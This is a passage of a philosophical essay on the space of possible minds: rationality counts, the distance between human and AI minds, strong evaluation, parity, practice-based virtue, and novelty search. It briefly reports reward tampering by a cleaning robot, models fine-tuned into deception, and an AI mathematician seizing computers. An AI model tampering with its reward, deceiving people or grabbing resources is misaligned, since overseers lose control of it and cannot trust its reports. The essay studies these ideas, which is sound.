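His most general case does allow them. Every computer program counts as an agent, and whatever output it produces counts as its goal. Every program that finishes is then rational, and only those that crash or run for ever fail. Gregory Chaitin, another mathematician, studied the chance that a program written by tossing coins will eventually finish. This chance is a definite number for any given programming language, but no method can calculate it to whatever accuracy we choose. Such a method would let us work out which programs finish, because the first 1,000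 binary digits of the number are enough to settle this for all programs of up to 1,000 bits. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. So nobody can compute what share of agents are rational in this case.

### What "most" depends on

Manheim acknowledges that his first result follows from how he set up the count. He allowed any combination of preferences and found that most combinations were inconsistent. If he had counted only rankings as preferences, every agent would have been rational. He thinks the chess result is more robust because perfect play is too hard to compute, so nobody can assume it from the start.

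His count gives every set of preferences the same weight. We could instead give more weight to those that are easy to describe, as Legg and Hutter did with environments when they halved the weight for every extra bit. A ranking of ten items takes about 22 bits to state, because 22 bits are just enough to give each of the 3,628,800 rankings its own label. An arbitrary set of preferences takes 45 bits, one for each pair. The total weights are then

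$$3{,}628{,}800 \times 2^{-22} \approx 0.87 \qquad\qquad 2^{45} \times 2^{-45} = 1$$

for the rankings and for all the other sets (the few million rankings make no visible difference to the second total). The consistent agents now have 0.87 out of 1.87, or about 46 per cent of the weight, instead of a ten-millionth.

This calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes that telling a machine what a ranking is takes no bits. If it took ten bits, the consistent agents' share would fall to about 1 in 1,200, still some 8,000 times as large as in Manheim's count. Some circular preferences are also easy to describe, such as the rules of rock, paper, scissors, which take one line. Weighting by simplicity favours rankings because they are regular, and it favours other regular patterns too.

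Counting everything equally can still favour simple minds. Suppose a machine reads a string of 100 bits, runs the program at the start of it and ignores whatever comes after the program's end. A program of 22 bits then appears at the start of $2^{78}$ different strings, and one of 45 bits at the start of only $2^{55}$. If every string counts once, the shorter program counts over 8 million times as much as the longer one. Anyone counting possible minds has to decide whether the $2^{78}$ strings that begin with the same program are one mind or $2^{78}$, just as they have to decide whether an ant colony is one mind or several hundred.

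We could also weight agents by how they come to exist. Suppose a process gives each agent a value for every item, but the agent misjudges 1 per cent of pairs at random. Its chance of getting all 45 pairs right is $0.99^{45}$, or about 64 per cent, so most agents from this process have no circles. The large language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested seem closer to these agents than to Manheim's coin-tossers, since under 1 per cent of their choices among three outcomes were circular.

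Manheim says we care about which agents are likely or plausible, not only about the whole space of possible agents. He suggests studying the agents that a training process produces, and notes that even a language model trained on records of chess games wins some of the time. He adds that training can reward the wrong thing, so an agent can score well in training without pursuing the intended goal.

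Claims about the goals of minds depend just as much on the choice of weighting. Yampolskiy hopes that a new science of minds will highlight "the inhumanity of most possible minds". He is probably right under any weighting that doesn't start from people, because human concerns take a long time to describe and a weighting by simplicity would favour simpler goals, such as making paperclips. But a claim about most possible minds can predict what real machines will be like only if the weighting resembles the way people make them, and engineers don't draw programs at random, with or without a preference for short ones.

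### How small is the human dot?

Yudkowsky's map of possible minds shows all human beings as a tiny dot. The dot lies inside an ellipse of minds that are cleverer than we are but still recognisably people, and that ellipse lies inside a larger region containing everything such minds might grow into. All other possible minds lie outside that region.

A dot on a map can be tiny because it contains few minds or because the minds in it are very alike. Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about how alike human minds are. Each child's brain grows from a mixture of two parents' genes, and the mixture works only if the parents' designs are nearly the same. This is a good reason to think that human brains share one basic plan. But to say how alike they are compared with other minds, we need a way to measure the distance between minds.

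Manheim suggests a distance measure for agents that only rank things. For each item, we count how many items each agent ranks above it and take the difference between the two counts. The distance is the sum of these differences. If the retired teacher ranks her garden first, the radio second and a quiet street third, and the man next door has the opposite order, the differences are 2, 0 and 2. The distance is 4, the largest possible for three items. If we add hunger, a bad burn and suffocation, and both neighbours rank these last in the same order, the distance is still 4. But the largest possible distance for six items is 18, so the neighbours now count as fairly close instead of complete opposites.

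Tests of intelligence and rationality resemble the short list, because psychologists choose questions that people answer differently. Yudkowsky has something more like the long list in mind. Both can be right about the same people, and neither list is correct for all purposes. Even if human minds formed only a very small dot on the long list, we could not infer from that whether people's goals are similar enough for them to live together in peace.

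Yudkowsky also says that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. People and petunias both use ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years, whereas two programs need not share any such part. This is plausible as a claim about possible designs, but it describes today's large language models poorly because developers train them in similar ways on much of the same text.

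### Minds made from human writing

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, find mates, compete for status and keep track of friends and enemies. Failing at any one of these could mean death, so evolution pushed animals towards general competence. A language model has to imitate human text, complete tasks and please users. Karpathy thinks this gives models much more uneven abilities than animals, because a model doesn't die if it miscounts the letters in "strawberry".

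He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with a non-animal intelligence, but a confusing one because they are trained on so much that people made. Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* describes humans and today's AIs as just two data points in a much larger range. We could infer little about the shape of that range from two independent points, and even less from these two, because the AIs learned from humans.

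How far a language model is from humans depends on the axis used to compare them. Shanahan considers such models very human-like in their use of language but otherwise stranger than a bee or an octopus, which have bodies and share some of our ancestry. Unlike a person in the middle of cooking, a model could be stopped between two words, left for a year and restarted without changing the next word. Models are also far from humans on the agency axis that Solé and colleagues use.

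There is still good reason to expect language models to be closer to us than a random program would be. A random program would almost certainly never produce a sentence. A model's output is nearly as useless before training, which repeatedly adjusts the model to make real human text more probable. To predict that text well, the model has to capture what people notice, fear and think worth mentioning, which a random program is unlikely to capture. For example, if a story describes a woman who knows about a better savings account, the model should assign some probability to her never switching to it.

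Being close to us in this way doesn't make a model kind, since the human writing it learned from includes the speech of villains. Fine-tuning made some models much more deceptive but no less capable, and their new behaviour was recognisably human. A model may also represent human goals without having them, as Sloman's neighbour represents the wish to please the fairies without sharing it. The argument from training therefore gives stronger support to claims about what models know about people than to claims about what they want, if they want anything.

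The argument also weakens as developers train models more by rewarding them for solving problems, because a reward for a correct answer contains no information about what people care about. Karpathy says developers increasingly train models this way.

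## Minds that act on meaning and do not optimise

When we map minds along an axis for goals, we assume that it makes sense to ask what any mind is trying to achieve. Some philosophers and biologists doubt this. They hold that people, and perhaps all living things, act because things mean something to them, and that describing this as maximising anything distorts it.

Writers who describe minds that act on meaning and do not optimise have different things in mind. The philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang argue that some things matter to people in ways that can't be weighed on a single scale. Some followers of Aristotle argue that rational people take part in practices such as mathematics or friendship, and don't aim at final goals beyond them. Some biologists argue that only a creature that can die has to make sense of its world. Any of these claims could be true without the others.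 For example, a bacterium can die but doesn't take part in practices, while an immortal being might still take part in friendship.

### Choices without a common scale

Suppose the retired teacher has a box of letters from a friend who has died. She promised the friend that she would keep them private, and nobody else knows about the promise. The friend's novels have since become famous, and a collector offers her $50,000 for the letters. The money would help her niece. She refuses to sell, and is ashamed that she hesitated.

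In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), Charles Taylor called this kind of judgment strong evaluation. In weak evaluation, a person gives up one desire only because it conflicts with another. A man who wants both lunch and a swim may skip lunch because the pool closes at one, but he has nothing against lunch. In strong evaluation, a person judges the desire itself as base or admirable. The teacher thinks wanting to sell the letters is disloyal, and would think so even if she had no other use for them. In a later essay, Taylor argued that something is an agent because things matter to it, not because it plans well. He called this mattering "significance". Some kinds of significance, such as shame, exist only for beings that can understand the standards they have failed to meet.

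People sometimes treat weighing options as a fault. In 2000 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital director who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the boy. If he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for deliberating. This is evidence of what people admire in others, but they may make their own decisions differently.

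An obvious objection is that the teacher does weigh loyalty against other things, and gives it a very large weight. She keeps the letters in an unlocked drawer because a safe would cost $300. If the safe would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that a burglar will take the letters and sell them, she seems to value keeping the secret at no more than $3 million (300 × 10,000). Taylor could answer that the teacher would not be betraying anyone if a burglar took the letters. The objector can then give the large weight to her own disloyal acts instead of to the secret getting out. This meets Taylor's answer, but it makes the teacher's goal partly about how she acts, which is a large part of what Taylor wanted to establish.

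Strong evaluation also depends on interpretation. The teacher's niece might persuade her that the friend would have loved to have readers for these letters, and that hiding them shows squeamishness rather than loyalty. The teacher might then give them to a library, although she has learned nothing new about what would happen if she did. Psychologists usually regard it as a mistake when a new description changes someone's choice. For example, more patients accept an operation when told that 90 per cent survive than when told that 10 per cent die. But most patients would say the wording should not have affected their choice if they saw the two descriptions side by side, while the teacher could compare her old and new understanding of the letters and still prefer the new one.

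*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that two things can be on a par, which is a fourth way to compare besides better, worse and equal. An example is the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, whose owner preferred neither, even with a dollar added to one of them. Some philosophers say that such options can't be compared. Chang replies by comparing Mozart's creativity with that of Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. Mozart was clearly more creative. Now imagine a series of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each very slightly better than the last. No single small step seems enough to turn a painter we can compare with Mozart into one we can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Yet neither was more creative than the other, and they weren't exactly equal either, since a slightly better Mozart wouldn't clearly surpass Michelangelo, so Chang concludes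 that they are on a par.

The philosopher John Broome thinks such cases are merely vague. Reasoning by small steps also seems to prove that nobody is bald, because losing one hair never makes the difference. Chang answers that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding how to use the word, but someone choosing between two careers still has a real question left after any such decision. She suggests that people can then commit to one career and so give themselves a reason they didn't have before.

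If Chang is right, a person facing a hard choice may have no best option. But as the economist Amartya Sen pointed out, she can still rule out every option that is worse than another.

### Doing mathematics well

Grietzer argues in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026) that rational people have no goals and instead align their actions with practices, a term he takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice is a network of actions, habits, standards and resources in which good actions tend to lead to more good actions of the same kind.

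His main example is Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists qualities such as elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems. He adds that the best work is also part of a larger story, because it builds on earlier good mathematics and leads to more. Tao finds it remarkable that work with one of these qualities tends to produce later work with many of the others.

Grietzer thinks mathematicians are right to care about the larger story for its own sake, and he takes the many good results that come from a feeling for that story as evidence. Someone who thinks in terms of final goals might say instead that only the proofs and theorems are valuable, and that the feeling is a useful means of getting them. People who defend research in quantum physics reason like Grietzer when they mention the technology it has made possible, since they don't mean that the physics is worth only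 as much as the technology.

A mathematician might want to do excellent mathematics herself, or she might want the world to contain as much of it as possible. Either aim would usually lead her to do the same mathematics, because doing the best mathematics she can is also about the best *mathematical* way to bring about more. An unusual exception would be if a billionaire promised $100 billion for mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand. Doing the long division would then be the best mathematical way to promote excellent mathematics, even though it is hardly excellent mathematics itself. The second aim could also give her reason to use threats, bribes or fraud, since these might do more for the subject than a good proof.

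Grietzer describes an agent that wants to promote mathematics mathematically, or kindness kindly. For qualities such as kindness and honesty, which apply to any activity, he proposes a rule for choosing between actions:

$$V(a) = f(x_a) + g(X_a)$$

Here $x_a$ is how honest the action $a$ is, and $X_a$ is how much honesty the agent can expect from all its later actions if it does $a$. Both $f$ and $g$ have upper limits, and the limit on $g$ is lower. Suppose $f(x_a)$ is just a mark for honesty out of 10, and $g(X_a) = 3X_a/(X_a+100)$, which never reaches 3. With invented numbers, a scientist's options might look like this:

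| Option | Honesty now | Expected later honesty | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistake in her last paper today | 9 | 50 | 10.0 |
| Correct it tomorrow, and today set up public records of all her future data | 8 | 900 | 10.7 |
| Forge a result to become head of research integrity | 0 | 9,900 | 3.0 |

She accepts a slightly less honest day for the sake of much more honesty later. But she would not forge the result for any amount of later honesty, because it can't make up for the honesty lost by forging. An agent that only maximised total honesty would forge the result if doing so led to enough honesty later.

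Under this rule, the agent chooses the action with the highest $V$, so it does maximise something. Grietzer acknowledges in his notes that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function. His target is an agent that cares about how the world turns out but, all else being equal, hardly cares what kind of action it took. So his claim that rational people have no goals amounts to saying that their aims include their way of acting. That is less startling, but it still rules out a paperclip maximiser, which would make paperclips by any method that worked.

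Critics object that a virtue describes a policy but gives no method for producing one. A chess program has a general method for turning intelligence into moves. It predicts where each move leads and picks the best, but there seems to be no such method for loyalty. A programmer could write instructions for each situation a loyal friend might face, but the list would never end. Defenders reply that virtue includes practical wisdom, which involves predicting consequences. The critics answer that somebody still has to say how the predictions lead to a choice.

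Grietzer's rule does give a method, as long as something can rate any action for honesty or kindness, including actions nobody has thought of before. He suggests that a language model could supply the ratings while developers train another system. If that worked, greater intelligence would help an agent both think of options and judge them. The objection would then apply equally to an agent that maximises human welfare, which also needs something to rate outcomes. In both cases, it is an open question whether learned ratings would remain accurate when a very capable agent searches for the highest-rated action.

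It's also unclear where a practice ends. A mathematician takes the bus to her office so that she can do mathematics, and an AI mathematician might take over the planet's computers for the same reason. Grietzer hopes that practices have natural boundaries and that general virtues such as kindness will govern whatever lies outside them, but he doesn't claim to have settled this. A reader of the Substack version of his essay asks in a comment what excellence would be for a machine. If a machine's nature is to optimise, Grietzer's formula becomes an instruction to optimise optimisation optimally, which has no content. If a machine has some other excellence, nobody has explained why it would resemble human virtue.

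Caring about the larger story of mathematics requires understanding it, which fits Jessica Taylor's point that simple minds can't have some goals. But a mind can understand that story without caring about it. A brilliant mathematician may lose interest in the subject, or use her skill only to win at poker.

### Creatures with something to lose

A chess program doesn't have to work out whether the colour of the table matters, because its programmers have already defined what counts as a move and what counts as winning. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, call this kind of predefined setting a small world. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody has listed everything that could matter, so they face the frame problem that Heylighen described. What is relevant also depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. For example, water is like thick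 syrup to a single-celled paramecium, which has to drill through it, while a porpoise hardly notices the thickness.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms pick out what is relevant. An algorithm that searched for the relevant features would need a list of features to search. To draw up that list, it would have to search for the relevant *kinds* of feature, which would require another list, and so on for ever. Organisms do manage to act, so they must pick out what is relevant in some other way. The researchers propose that organisms can do this because they constantly rebuild themselves. An organism's enzymes make the parts that make its enzymes, and if this stops, it dies. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad because of what they do to this process. A machine's purposes come from its makers or users, but an organism has a purpose of its own,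 which is to stay alive.

According to this argument, every organism has a goal but no complete list of options from which to choose the best.

The endless series of searches would be a problem for organisms too if they had to begin from nothing, but bacteria inherit habits that worked for their ancestors, as Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge. These habits can be rigid. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that bacteria swam towards some chemicals they couldn't use as food and ignored others that they could. They were following their receptors, whether or not this kept them alive. Training could give a program its starting habits in much the same way. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that people still choose the training, which is true, but a program could have such habits even if they came from a different source.

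The researchers also rely on the biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed that no computation can capture the circular way in which living things produce themselves. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, dispute this. In Rosen's notation,

$$B = f(A), \qquad f = \Phi(B), \qquad \Phi = B(f)$$

Here $A$ is the food and energy an organism takes in, $f$ is the machinery that processes it, such as enzymes, $B$ is the resulting chemistry, and $\Phi$ is whatever repairs the machinery. Each of $f$, $\Phi$ and $B$ acts as a process and is also a product of the others. $B$, for example, is a result in the first equation, an input in the second and a process in the third. Although this looks impossible to program, the lambda calculus, a notation from the 1930s that underlies some programming languages, allows one expression to play all three roles.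 It can also handle definitions that refer to themselves, because it contains an operator $Y$ for which $YM = M(YM)$ for any $M$.

Mossio and colleagues therefore see no obstacle in principle to simulating this circle. They accept that a computer running the simulation would not produce its own hardware the way an organism produces its own body, and that life may have other properties that are harder to compute. It is disputed whether a simulation of caring about something would actually care, as a simulated calculator gives correct answers, or would only model caring, as a simulated stomach models digestion without digesting anything.

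Some researchers sympathetic to this approach want clearer tests of agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, warn that treating agency as a basic property of life risks vitalism, the old idea that living things contain a special force. They also think that maintaining a stable state is too weak a test, since a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all do it. On their account, an organism becomes an agent when it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They want every claim of agency to specify experiments that could refute it.

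According to Jaeger and colleagues, motivation ultimately comes from mortality, because a system that can't die or suffer damage has no reason to act. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, connects valuing with mortality in a different sense. An ordinary program is "immortal" because people can copy it to another computer. Copying works only because computers suppress the random fluctuations in their parts. In a brain, he argues, such fluctuations contribute to thinking and wanting, so the mind can't be separated from its body and dies with it.

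Kiefer uses this to explain a difference between machines and people. A cleaning robot whose reward depends on seeing no mess may switch off its camera. A cleverer robot might alter the stored number that records its reward. But it would have no motive to change the rule that makes it seek high numbers, since it judges every change by that rule. People do change their own drives, for example by working to overcome a fear or by meditating. Kiefer thinks they can because living things tend to maximise entropy, which roughly means spreading over as many different states as their structure allows.

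On this theory, living things are free from any single goal because they are maximising something else. The theory is also so broad that, as Kiefer accepts, it makes plankton "deeply aligned" with human beings, and he accepts that some readers will find a vital force in it. Random fluctuations might explain why a creature tries new things, but it's hard to see how they could make anything matter to it. The appeal to death has a similar weakness. If the teacher learned that she could never die or be injured, her niece's unhappiness would presumably still matter to her. Mortality may well explain how animals came to care about things without being part of what caring is.

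### A search with no destination

A computer experiment shows that dropping a goal can sometimes be the best way to reach it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method is to test many networks, keep those whose robots finish nearest the exit, make slightly altered copies of them and repeat. Lehman and Stanley instead kept the networks whose robots finished somewhere new. They scored each finishing point $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ nearest points that other robots had reached:

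$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are those points. With $k = 3$, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 units from its nearest predecessors scores 3. One that stops 20, 30 and 40 units from them scores 30, even if it is further from the exit.

In the easier of two mazes, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average to find a way out, and the usual method needed about 56,000. The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, and the real route at first led away from it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. The usual method solved it in 3, which was no better than keeping networks at random (4 of 40).

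The usual method gets stuck in dead ends near the exit because, once a robot has reached one, almost every change lowers its score. Under novelty search, a dead end stops scoring highly as soon as a few robots have been in it. This advantage depends on the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside, and novelty search rarely found the exit either.

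Novelty search is still optimisation in one sense, since it keeps the highest-scoring networks in every round. But it has no fixed ranking of finishing points, because each point loses value once robots have reached it. We could describe the whole search as trying to reach as many different places as possible. This short description correctly predicts what the search will do, including its failure when the wall is missing.

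Lehman and Stanley chose what counted as novelty in the search by comparing where the robots finished. If they had compared how often the robots' wheels turned, the search would have produced robots that varied in that instead. The individual robots were not seeking novelty, since each one only followed its network. The experiment is therefore evidence about how to find good solutions, but only a suggestive analogy for a mind that explores without a goal.

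### When "it maximises something" predicts

We can describe any agent as a maximiser, because some utility function fits any behaviour, even a creature's twitches. We could say that the teacher maximises a mixture of her niece's welfare and her own loyalty, and that the scientist maximises $V$. The fact that such a description fits does not by itself show that the agent is optimising. The description is informative if it is shorter than a list of what the agent did and also predicts what the agent will do next.

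Suppose we record 100 choices, each between two equally likely options. A plain list of them takes 100 bits. If a goal that takes 20 bits to state predicts 95 of the choices correctly, we also have to record where it went wrong, which takes about

$$100 \times \left(-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05\right) \approx 29 \text{ bits}$$

The total is 49 bits, so the goal captures a real pattern. If the goal had so many exceptions that it took 80 bits to state, the total would be 109 bits and the list would be shorter. We would then have no reason to say that the agent has this goal, though it might have a simpler one we haven't thought of.

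Two short descriptions can fit the same past behaviour and still make different predictions. Suppose a clerk at a weather station writes down the temperature every morning. We could say that she follows a rule, "write what the thermometer shows", or that she has a goal, "make the record match the thermometer". One day she writes 15 degrees in ink, then looks again and sees that the thermometer shows 14. If she has only the goal, she might warm the thermometer with her hand until it shows 15. That is a risky prediction, and it fails if she corrects her entry instead. A critic who still wants to describe her as pursuing a goal can change the goal to "make the record match the thermometer, but only by writing", but this restates the rule and predicts nothing new.

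### Observations that would tell them apart

No single observation could distinguish a mind that acts on meaning from every possible optimiser, because a critic can always add another exception to the goal they attribute to it. But some experiments would force the critic to add many exceptions.

One way to test whether an agent is optimising is to offer it the chance to do something once in order to avoid doing it more often later. Suppose a scientist could forge one result now to avoid a situation in which she would probably forge five later. She should accept if she wants as little forgery as possible, but if she wants to act honestly she should refuse, even if the five became fifty. A critic who thinks she is still optimising can say that her goal is to avoid forgery *today*, but that would be an odd goal unless it came from caring about how she acts.

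One way to test for parity is to see how a person responds to more information. If she hesitates between two jobs because she thinks one is better but does not know which, she should be willing to pay for advice, and a large enough rise in salary should settle the matter. If the jobs are on a par, she will lose interest in advice once she knows them well, and a modest rise will still not decide it. Chang's view also implies that committing to one job will change how she treats later choices, for example by leading her to turn down offers that would have tempted her before. She would have no reason to treat them differently if she had merely tossed a coin between equally good jobs.

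Experimenters could test whether an agent's values depend on what it needs to survive by gradually making its food useless and a previously useless substance nourishing. A creature that makes sense of its world in the way Jaeger and colleagues describe should come to treat the new substance as good, either within its lifetime or over generations. A system with a fixed goal of collecting the old food would keep doing so until it starved. A program could also learn to make the switch, so passing the test would not show that the agent is alive.

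The most informative experiment may be to offer an agent the power to make its present standards permanent. A paperclip maximiser should accept, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. But a mathematician like Tao should refuse, because he expects good mathematics to change mathematicians' ideas of what good mathematics is. An optimiser that was still learning its goal would also refuse, so the experimenters would have to repeat the offer once it had finished learning.
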